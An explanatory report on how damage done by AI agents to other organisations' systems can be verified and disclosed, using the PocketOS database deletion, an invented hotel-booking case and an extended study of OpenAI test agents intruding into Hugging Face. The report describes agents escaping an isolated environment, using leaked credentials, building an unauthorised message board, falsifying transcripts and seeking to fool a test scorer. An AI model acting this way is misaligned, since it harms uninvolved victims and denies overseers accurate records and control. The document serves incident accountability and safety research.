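# Reporting damage by AI agents to other people's systems: how to verify the report and protect the victims

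## Who needs to know what after an agent causes damage

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and takes many steps on its own to complete a task. Because agents act on real systems, a mistaken or unauthorised step can delete or alter things belonging to people who never chose to use one. The organisation that ran the agent may afterwards write an event report describing what the agent did. Outsiders have good reason to want proof that the report is accurate, since the organisation often has the most to lose from it. However, the records that would provide this proof can identify the victim or show someone else how to repeat the damage.

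In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Companies seldom volunteer this kind of news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies behind the systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These filings are meant for investors, so the figure would not include private warnings to the people harmed.

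### The bodies involved

According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), security teams reporting an intrusion habitually assume that a malicious actor exploited a weakness in a system and that the system's operator is the victim. When an agent causes damage, the organisation running it may have intended no harm, and the victim may be a business that organisation has never dealt with.

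Several organisations can stand between a model and the people it harms, as a deletion in April 2026 shows. According to *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Anthropic was the developer of the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere built Cursor, the agent product that connected the model to tools. PocketOS was the operator, meaning the organisation or person running the agent when the damage happened. Railway, a cloud host, was the platform, meaning the service through which the agent acted and which carried out its command. The car-rental businesses were affected parties, meaning owners or users of a system the agent damaged or entered without permission, who had no part in running the agent. The harm also reached the rental businesses'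 customers. TechRound reported, from the PocketOS founder's account, that rental staff could not find bookings for customers arriving to collect their cars.

PocketOS lost data too, but unlike its customers, it had chosen to run the agent and could see what the agent had done. In other cases, the developer and the operator are the same company. OpenAI, for example, had both developed and run the models that entered Hugging Face. Even then, the evidence is held in several places. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single actor sees every sign of harm, because the signs are spread among cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers.

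In an invented case, a conference organiser runs an agent to clear old entries from its own calendar. The agent reaches hotel reservations through a connector, a third company whose platform links the software of different businesses. The connector has issued the organiser an access token, a string of characters that grants access to a system. The token is meant for managing the organiser's own bookings, but it gives access to everyone's. The agent deletes 400 booking records from a reservation service that belongs to another company and that small hotels rely on. The organiser is the operator, the connector is the platform, and the reservation service is the affected party, along with its hotels and their guests. The model was developed by a laboratory that doesn't know any of these parties, and a software firm sold the organiser the finished agent.

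### Flaws and events, notice and publication

The over-powerful token is a flaw, a lasting property of a product whether or not it harms anyone, while the loss of 400 bookings on a Tuesday is an event that happened once to a particular victim. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems, makes a similar distinction. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of policy on matters such as safety or security, and an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

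The connector's maker can repair its tokens for every customer at once, and a vulnerability record (a public entry describing a flaw in a product) would warn them all, but the repair won't restore any bookings. The reservation service can restore them, though the same kind of token may go on working elsewhere. Some events involve no product flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that entered other companies' systems partly through weak passwords, which no software maker could have patched.

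Notifying the victim is a separate task from publishing a report. On 27 July 2026, Anthropic sent private notices to the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and it published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. A victim in that position won't learn that it was affected from a public report that leaves out its name, so it depends on the private notice. The reservation service needs to know within hours which records disappeared, when, and through which account. It cannot wait for an embargo to end. An embargo is a period of silence that the person who finds a flaw and the maker of the product often agree on while the flaw is being fixed.

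A useful private notice also includes indicators of compromise, which are traces that let others look for the same intruder in their own logs. NIST, the US standards body, defines them in *Indicator of Compromise* as technical signs that an attack is imminent, under way or already past. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) gives typical examples, including network addresses, domain names and hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents. If the notice gave the address from which the organiser's agent worked, the connector's other customers could search last week's records for visits they had missed. A match would be only a lead, since an address can serve legitimate traffic as well. A hash is far more precise, but even a trivial change to the file produces a new one.

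### Four claims in one report

An event report on the 400 bookings makes four claims: the event happened, this agent caused it, the damage was as extensive as reported, and the repair worked. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

The reservation service can easily check in its database that bookings disappeared, and the connector can confirm from its server log that delete requests arrived. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the company reconstructed a timeline by itself from more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used.

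A platform may see even less. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the request that destroyed the PocketOS database carried valid credentials, and that Railway's interface handled it the same way as a command from a person's terminal or an automated script. To tie the act to an agent, an investigator normally needs the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The operator or the developer usually holds it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a fuller record, the activity log, which also includes the instructions the agent received and any outside material it read. They caution that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the reasoning behind its actions, so the tool calls are more reliable evidence. The transcript may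 also have been deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they ordinarily stored nothing.

A report also has to identify the agent exactly. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version and the product through which it ran, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Responsibility is a separate question. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. The paper asks whether the agent, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted access or the model provider is responsible. A transcript can establish that the agent sent the command without settling who is to blame.

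Estimates of the damage can change within days. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an intergovernmental monitor, listed a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reported that the last available backup was three months old. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown, and link later reports to the first, which would have suited this case well.

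Even an exact count takes more than one record. Suppose the reservation service compares its database with the copy it saved at two o'clock that morning and finds 397 bookings missing. Guests had cancelled nine of those. The agent also deleted 12 bookings made after two o'clock, which the comparison misses because they were never in the saved copy. The agent therefore deleted 397 − 9 + 12 = 400 bookings, but nobody can calculate that without the server log, which lists each deletion.

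Repair means recovering the data and preventing a recurrence. To prevent a recurrence, Railway made deletions through its interface wait 48 hours, which any customer could test by deleting a scrap database. Only PocketOS could judge whether its records were complete, and in the post that Tom's Hardware quoted, the founder was relaying what Railway's chief executive had said. In the invented case, restoring the two o'clock copy would bring back 388 of the 400 bookings, miss the other 12 and revive nine that guests had cancelled. It would be roughly true to say "We have restored the data", but the 12 guests whose bookings were missing would still arrive to find no room.

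A regulator with the power to demand records could in principle check all four claims, but it may not publish its findings. Under the EU's AI Act, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to authorities and not to the public. An outside investigator can check whatever the parties hand over. The public can check very little directly and has to look for corroboration, meaning support from a party that holds its own evidence. If the organiser and the model's developer both confirm the deletion after reading the same transcript, their confirmations count as one source. Confirmation by the reservation service, from its own database, would be a second source.

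### What the evidence can expose

A report can reveal the victim's identity without naming the victim. "A booking service for small hotels lost 400 records on Tuesday afternoon" is enough for anyone who saw the outage notice. Working out who an unnamed affected party is from details in a report and traces elsewhere is called re-identification. Pustozerova and colleagues favour replacing narrative with categories broad enough that many reports fall into each, because a rare combination of categories can itself identify a case. This removes a lot of useful information, since an outsider would also need the time, the number of records and the type of business to compare the report with anything else.

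Publication can also reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. The PocketOS founder said, according to heise online, that the company had created its token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete live data. Other Railway customers may have held equally powerful tokens. Withholding details of such a weakness protects nobody once the platform has fixed it, but a victim's name stays sensitive for much longer.

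The evidence also contains private data, because a transcript includes whatever the agent read. For the 400 bookings, that means guests' names and travel dates, and quite possibly the token. Hugging Face ended up analysing its intruder's log on its own machines, and saw it as a benefit that none of the credentials in the log had left those machines.

Lastly, a report can draw attention to individuals, such as the employee who gave the agent its task or the engineer who issued the token. The AI Incident Database names both PocketOS and its founder as deployers of the agent. The founder had chosen to tell the story publicly, a choice an engineer at the connector would not have had.

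Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence an organisation keeps from the information it discloses. Another reason they give is that, where reporting is compulsory, an attacker could damage a system just to force its owner to reveal secrets in the report. They leave open which evidence should be disclosed. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the report and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask. For the 400 bookings, the choice of what to disclose concerns five pieces of evidence.

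| Evidence | Who holds it | What it proves | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server log | The connector | 400 delete requests arrived, at these times, under this token | Network addresses, account names, how the service is laid out |
| Transcript | The organiser or the developer | This agent issued the requests, and on what instructions | Guests' data, employees' prompts, the route to the records |
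| Access token | The organiser and the connector | Which account had permission, and how far it reached; not whether a person, a script or an agent used it | The account's owner, and a working key until the connector cancels it |
| Database comparison | The reservation service | Which records differ between two moments and, after the repair, which came back | Guests' and hotels' details, the size of the business |
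| Victim's statement | The reservation service | A party outside the organiser's control confirms the loss and the state of the repair | The victim's identity, if the victim signs it |

The connector can cancel the token and describe what it allowed, so nobody needs to publish it. The victim's statement is the weakest technical evidence but the most useful to the public, because the victim has the least reason to play down the damage. An unsigned statement protects the victim but is much less useful to the public, unless someone readers trust confirms where it came from.

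The server log and the transcript are most useful together. If the log lists 400 deletions within one minute and the transcript contains 400 delete calls in the same minute, an investigator who has both can tie the act to the agent. Clocks on different machines disagree, so matching request numbers is safer than matching times. Someone outside both companies has to compare the two records, and the reservation service has to trust that person with its guests' names, but neither the connector nor the organiser has to publish its record.

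## OpenAI and Hugging Face: the victim reported first

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim had the server logs and the operator had the transcripts, as in the hotel bookings case. For about a week, neither company knew that the other had the rest of the evidence. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents had entered its systems, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own.

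The intrusion began during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents escaped an environment designed to keep them off the internet, used credentials that other people had left exposed online, and entered part of the systems that run Hugging Face's public service. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed these actions to the agents' attempts to solve the test and said it had intended none of them.

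### From 11 July to 26 August

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), begins earlier, with the first logged action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. At that point the agents had reached only a third party's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off access.

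Three days later, on 16 July, Hugging Face published its notice, naming itself as the victim. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and said it would contact affected parties directly. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. Public advice like this can reach victims the company has not yet identified, whereas a private notice cannot.

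Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, which relays a Reuters story, reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its own agent as the source. Hugging Face therefore had no suspect to name. It considered that the agents might be running on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Both possibilities suggest a malicious user. Hugging Face did not consider that a company might have been testing its own models with reduced safeguards.

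On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity in the company's research systems. Agents in a later test run were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff traced the activity to the test and began stopping it at 17:37 UTC, but they had no reason yet to connect it to Hugging Face. They found the connection on 20 July, after contacting Hugging Face about some credentials, and OpenAI published its first account the next day.

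Both companies then published more details. On 27 July Hugging Face released a technical companion to its notice, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which describes the intrusion step by step, with examples of the commands the agents ran. OpenAI added dated updates above its original text on 28 and 29 July. Its staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology drawn from a video of the talk. The technical report of 26 August ends with OpenAI's own table of events, most timed to the minute.

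### How the companies matched their evidence

OpenAI's investigators had found that the agents were keeping files in an account on an outside storage service. They preserved those files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its investigators had come across the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server that ran Artifactory, a product that stores software packages.

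Each match alone could have an innocent explanation, but it is very hard to believe that all of them were coincidences. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. The login for the storage account had leaked too, so a second intruder could have used that account. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so the hostname may have come from a server that connected for ordinary reasons. For them all to be coincidences, an unrelated intruder would have had to take the same credentials and use the same storage account, while an OpenAI server happened to turn up in the same investigation.

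The comparison was also a real test, because neither company could have shaped its evidence to fit the other's. Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials before OpenAI asked about them, and OpenAI had preserved the stored files before Hugging Face described its findings.

A statement from either company alone would have proved less. Hugging Face could show that an intrusion had happened and what it had reached, but if it had accused OpenAI because of a hostname, OpenAI could have attributed the hostname to its ordinary use of the site. If only OpenAI had reported the intrusion, readers would probably have believed that it was responsible, since companies rarely invent such things about themselves. But they would have had less reason to believe its account of the damage, because OpenAI benefits if the damage looks small. Hugging Face's log makes it harder for OpenAI to leave out what happened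 on Hugging Face's own systems.

The log also provides a little evidence about motive. OpenAI had said that the agents were only trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. His statement is useful support for OpenAI's explanation because a victim has little reason to excuse an intruder. But a server log doesn't record why an agent acted, and the outside reviewers who later read the transcripts gave a different explanation of what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

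Agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence after 20 July. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical account and gave Hugging Face's security team access to a programme for defenders who use its models. Hugging Face's chief executive supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's announcement. None of this suggests that either company misreported anything, but the 16 July notice is the only one of these documents that Hugging Face wrote without OpenAI's help.

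Most of what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network has no equivalent of Hugging Face's log. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and gave transcripts to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for a separate review. Such checks can find errors in OpenAI's findings but do not corroborate them.

The public cannot repeat the comparison. In its replay, Hugging Face removed or generalised live credentials, hostnames and indicators of compromise, but showed the agents' techniques as it had observed them. This carried less risk for Hugging Face itself because it had already closed the routes the agents had used to get in. Removing the hostnames took away one of the three matches, and without the indicators other companies have less to search for in their own logs. OpenAI published less of its raw evidence than Hugging Face did. Forlini (2026) noted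 in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report contained no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. The report also left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

OpenAI's report does not give the date on which Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, when OpenAI called as a worried customer, the two companies could have made the link three days earlier by comparing traces. This would not have helped contain the intrusion at Hugging Face, which was already over, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to stop its tests before 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

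### Named, quoted and unnamed

Hugging Face chose to name itself. The other affected parties had less say in how they appeared, and OpenAI treated them in different ways.

OpenAI disclosed in its 28 July update that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion. They had relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI did not name the services, but the press named one almost at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the agents had worked from a sandbox hosted by Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code. Modal replied in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agents had exploited a flaw in a customer's code and had not compromised Modal's own platform. OpenAI named Modal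 in its August report and quoted a similar assurance.

Once Modal had been publicly named, it could respond, and its response is a form of corroboration. The customer fared worse, because it was the customer's software that the agents had broken into, and Modal's statement drew attention to it. OpenAI did not name the customer but did name the application, CyberGym. The application shares its name with a cybersecurity benchmark, which is a strong clue to who runs it. The report contains no statement from the customer.

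OpenAI's report identifies the service where the agents kept their files only as "Organization 1". One of its users had exposed a login, and between 9 and 13 July the agents used that person's account to store credentials, data and code. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that Organization 1 was affected beyond this account. Hugging Face's investigation partly supports this, since it found the same account. Only OpenAI's statement supports the claim that nothing else at Organization 1 was affected. Organization 1 may well agree, but it cannot say so publicly without giving up its anonymity.

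That anonymity may not last. OpenAI's report describes the kinds of files that the account held and how the agents used them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation of 25 September built from public information, names services that the agents used and offers its evidence for download. A reader can compare these names with OpenAI's description and guess which company was involved. Because the agents passed through so many public services, that guess could be wrong and link the incident to a company that had no such problem.

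OpenAI also said that it would continue to notify "service owners" directly. An account holder whose exposed password the agents had used would therefore hear of it only if the service passed the warning on. The same applies to the Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents found, and to the user from whose account they copied a private 731 MB file. For these people, the general advice in Hugging Face's first notice may have been their earliest warning.

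### What changed after the first accounts

The main revisions concern the model, the other services, the scale of the intrusion and the events that preceded it.

| Subject | First public account | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Hugging Face, 16 July: unknown. OpenAI, 21 July: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | OpenAI, 28 July: the second model was a research prototype never meant for release |
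| Other services | OpenAI, 21 July: no accounts on other services mentioned | OpenAI, 28 July: four accounts on four services, and a few more in other tests |
| Scale | Hugging Face, 16 July: more than 17,000 recorded events | Hugging Face, replay: 17,613 actions. Redwood Research, August: about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Material taken | Hugging Face, 16 July: access to limited internal datasets and several credentials; customer data still under assessment | OpenAI, 26 August: also four private code repositories and private data from a user's account |
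| Earlier warning signs | OpenAI, 21 July: none mentioned | Willison, from OpenAI's talk of 5 August: a series of events from May onwards |
| Earlier contact with Hugging Face | OpenAI, 21 July: none mentioned | OpenAI, 26 August: agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May |

Hugging Face's figure for recorded events hardly changed, because the company had counted them in its own log before it published anything. The number of agents came much later, from OpenAI's side. A victim's log lists actions, and many agents can share one account or machine, so Hugging Face could describe a swarm of agents but could not easily count them.

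The warning signs are the most serious addition. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the same cybersecurity test but advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported after the talk that in early July the agents overloaded the server that held software packages and caused an outage. Staff who investigated on 5 July found that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and reported the flaw, one of several in the product, to the maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

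Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that the public account changed because the evidence changed, and that Hugging Face's first notice had the right level of certainty. This is fair to Hugging Face, which had said that it did not know which model was involved and had not finished assessing customers' data. It fits OpenAI less well, because by 21 July some of its staff had already investigated both the June alert and the July outage. OpenAI later said that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how much the agents were communicating. The people who wrote the July account may not have known the history either, but the company already had the evidence and did not publish it until August.

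One sentence in the July account misled readers about who had discovered the attack. After describing how the models had got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the 19 July alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, and that OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face only through credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The July sentence may be true of that activity, but a reader would naturally have taken it to refer to the intrusion OpenAI had just described, which Hugging Face had detected and stopped by itself.

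In September, after OpenAI's August report, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, revealed that agents had hijacked user accounts and searched Hugging Face's site for vulnerabilities as early as May. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found signs that the agents were mapping parts of Hugging Face's network, and that OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing the findings. The August report had already described the use of exposed tokens in May, including a second user's account, but had not presented this as probing. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found direct evidence that the May activity led to the July attack.

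### Publishing early or waiting

If OpenAI had waited for its full report, Hugging Face and its users could have gone another 36 days without a public explanation of who had taken their data. Many would have assumed it was a criminal, as Hugging Face's notice had suggested. Other companies would have had no reason to look for OpenAI's agents in their logs. Waiting would not have produced a complete account either, since outsiders were still adding details in September.

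The main drawback of publishing early was that OpenAI made claims it could not yet support. On 21 July it already had the matching evidence to establish that its models were responsible. It could not yet establish how many services the agents had touched, and it would have done better to say so, as Hugging Face had done about customers' data. OpenAI called its findings preliminary but did not specify which were likely to change.

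A correction is easier to use when it identifies the statement it corrects. On 28 July, OpenAI referred to the "pre-release model" in its first account and explained what that model really was, so readers could see which statement to revise. Neither of the two July updates addressed the sentence about internal discovery, so readers could correct it only by comparing it with a 37-page report published five weeks later.

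On balance, the early accounts served readers better than silence until 26 August would have. The case for publishing early is strongest for facts that both companies' evidence already supported and for advice users could act on immediately. It is weaker for statements about cause and extent, where OpenAI knew less and had more to gain from a favourable first impression.

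## The METR and Redwood Research review of the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its technical report, three outside researchers who had studied the agents' transcripts published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was under contract to METR. According to Fortune, their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

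The public cannot read the transcripts and has to rely on people who have. How much it can rely on them depends on what OpenAI let the reviewers see, ask and publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed terms on 29 July. The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but worked there for six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR took no payment, following its usual policy, but OpenAI gave the reviewers free use of its models for the investigation. The reviewers valued this use at about $400,000.

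OpenAI chose the dates the review would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The reviewers agreed to answer seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

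The evidence comprised more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up to communicate with one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Semafor compared the transcripts' length to that of 10,000 typical novels.

The reviewers began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps in two successive drafts, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, covering agents that had used the message board. The broader set was better evidence because a simple search for use of the board left OpenAI less room to choose what the reviewers saw.

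To check how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript that each came from. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good test, since removing an awkward transcript would leave messages on the board with no matching transcript. But OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the messages, so the test could not detect anything missing from both. The reviewers could request more data and question staff, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

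The reviewers also could not run the research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and that its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers could therefore study what the agents had done, but could not test whether the prototype would do the same again in a similar situation.

Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attacking agents. The model missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent using stolen credentials had acted maliciously. The reviewers did not catch the model lying, but were not confident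 that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand and relied on the model for much of the rest, so their individual anecdotes are less certain than if a person had read each transcript in full.

### What OpenAI could remove

The reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. When it did, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. To address anything they had failed to agree on, the reviewers stated on the cover that, except where they had noted otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

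OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the research prototype, and the reviewers noted the omission. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can identify the paraphrases but cannot check whether they make an agent sound more or less deliberate than it was.

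These removals protected OpenAI, but the reviewers also made one omission that protected outside parties who may have been affected. In listing the search terms OpenAI had used to select transcripts, they left out those that named outside services nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. Readers lost very little, because they could still understand how OpenAI had made its selection.

A reassuring statement on the cover is informative only if the reviewers could have published a worrying one. METR has since published a worrying one in the summary at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that its conclusions rest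 largely on METR's word. Readers of the Hugging Face review can judge more of the evidence themselves.

The cover statement concerns missing information, but OpenAI also influenced the review by commenting on drafts. In response, the reviewers made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They said in a footnote that they were worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their factual claims. The footnote is unusually candid, but readers still cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. The counts and the order of events are safer to rely on than the review's tone, including its praise for OpenAI.

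### What the outsiders found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined it. With so many agents involved, it is hard to blame the intrusion on a few faulty runs. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought helping the others would be useful.

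The reviewers also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. By contrast, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* relayed the usual explanation from July, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. The test's creators estimated that this was true of 30–40% of the target programs. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

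Some agents had other reasons, including the search for specific solutions, credentials and shared infrastructure (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The main motive matters to the victims because it suggests which data the agents were after. They hoped to find records of other people's runs of the same test, so users who had stored such records had more reason to worry than the July explanation implied.

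Written reasoning is not conclusive evidence, especially when another AI model has summarised it. The agents' messages on the board help, because the agents used them to divide up work and then carried it out. OpenAI's agreement with the findings adds little evidence, since the company drew on the reviewers' work when it wrote its own report.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The reviewers found only small, obvious examples, but could not rule out subtler ones.

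An investigator therefore has to compare an operator's transcripts with records that the agent could not alter. In the case of the 400 hotel bookings, suppose the transcript contains 380 delete calls and the connector's server log contains 400 delete requests from the same agent. The transcript would be wrong even if the organiser had passed it on exactly as its systems stored it. The investigator should believe the connector's log, as long as the agent's token gave it no way to change that log.

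OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the machines that stored it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any way that mattered, but they could not check the last days, which were out of scope and for which they had no transcripts. There would have been less doubt if OpenAI had copied the board earlier.

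The reviewers compared one important fact with evidence from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts showed the agents losing access at that time. Matching the transcripts against all 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's log would be a much stricter test. The victim's log does not cover the operator's own network, so an investigator needs a second log there, on a machine the agent cannot write to, to check what the agent did inside it.

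### What the reviewers did not check

The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI had investigated and responded properly. They could therefore help establish that the event happened and that OpenAI's agents caused it, but readers still depended on the companies to learn how much damage was done and how well it was repaired. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. The reviewers had no mandate to judge whether these changes would prevent a recurrence.

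The review's dates also excluded an earlier incident. On 4 September, nine days after the review came out, other researchers revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, leaving about 18,000 posts. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dated the first successful post to 24 May and the end of the activity to 22 June, four days before the review's start date. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI must have known about it, partly because visitors from its network addresses had appeared on the wiki just before the posts stopped.

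OpenAI had told the reviewers that it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator control of an internal server that day. The reason is plausible, but checking it was also out of scope. In its reply to the revelations, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that no clear standard existed for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use, and promised to share a framework. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI did not publish a report at once, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving the episode out of a technical report on very similar behaviour two months later.

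The wiki episode also affects how to interpret the reviewers' answer to the seventh question, which OpenAI had added. They found that the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This is probably true of the July attack. But according to Mowshowitz, the agents on the wiki had ordinary web-search tasks, so agents could set up unauthorised message boards even without a hacking test. The reviewers could not have taken this into account, because they had agreed not to ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

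### Access by invitation

In a 9 September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had refused the reviewers any information and why it had given them data from such a short period. He called for mandatory independent audits. Mowshowitz argued that AI companies should not be able to decide whether to disclose such incidents.

OpenAI extended the reviewers' visit twice, gave them over a thousand transcripts and raised the limits on their use of its models so that they could get through the material. But it could have refused any of this. A reviewer who wants to be invited again has a reason to be gentle, and a company can choose another reviewer if it dislikes the result.

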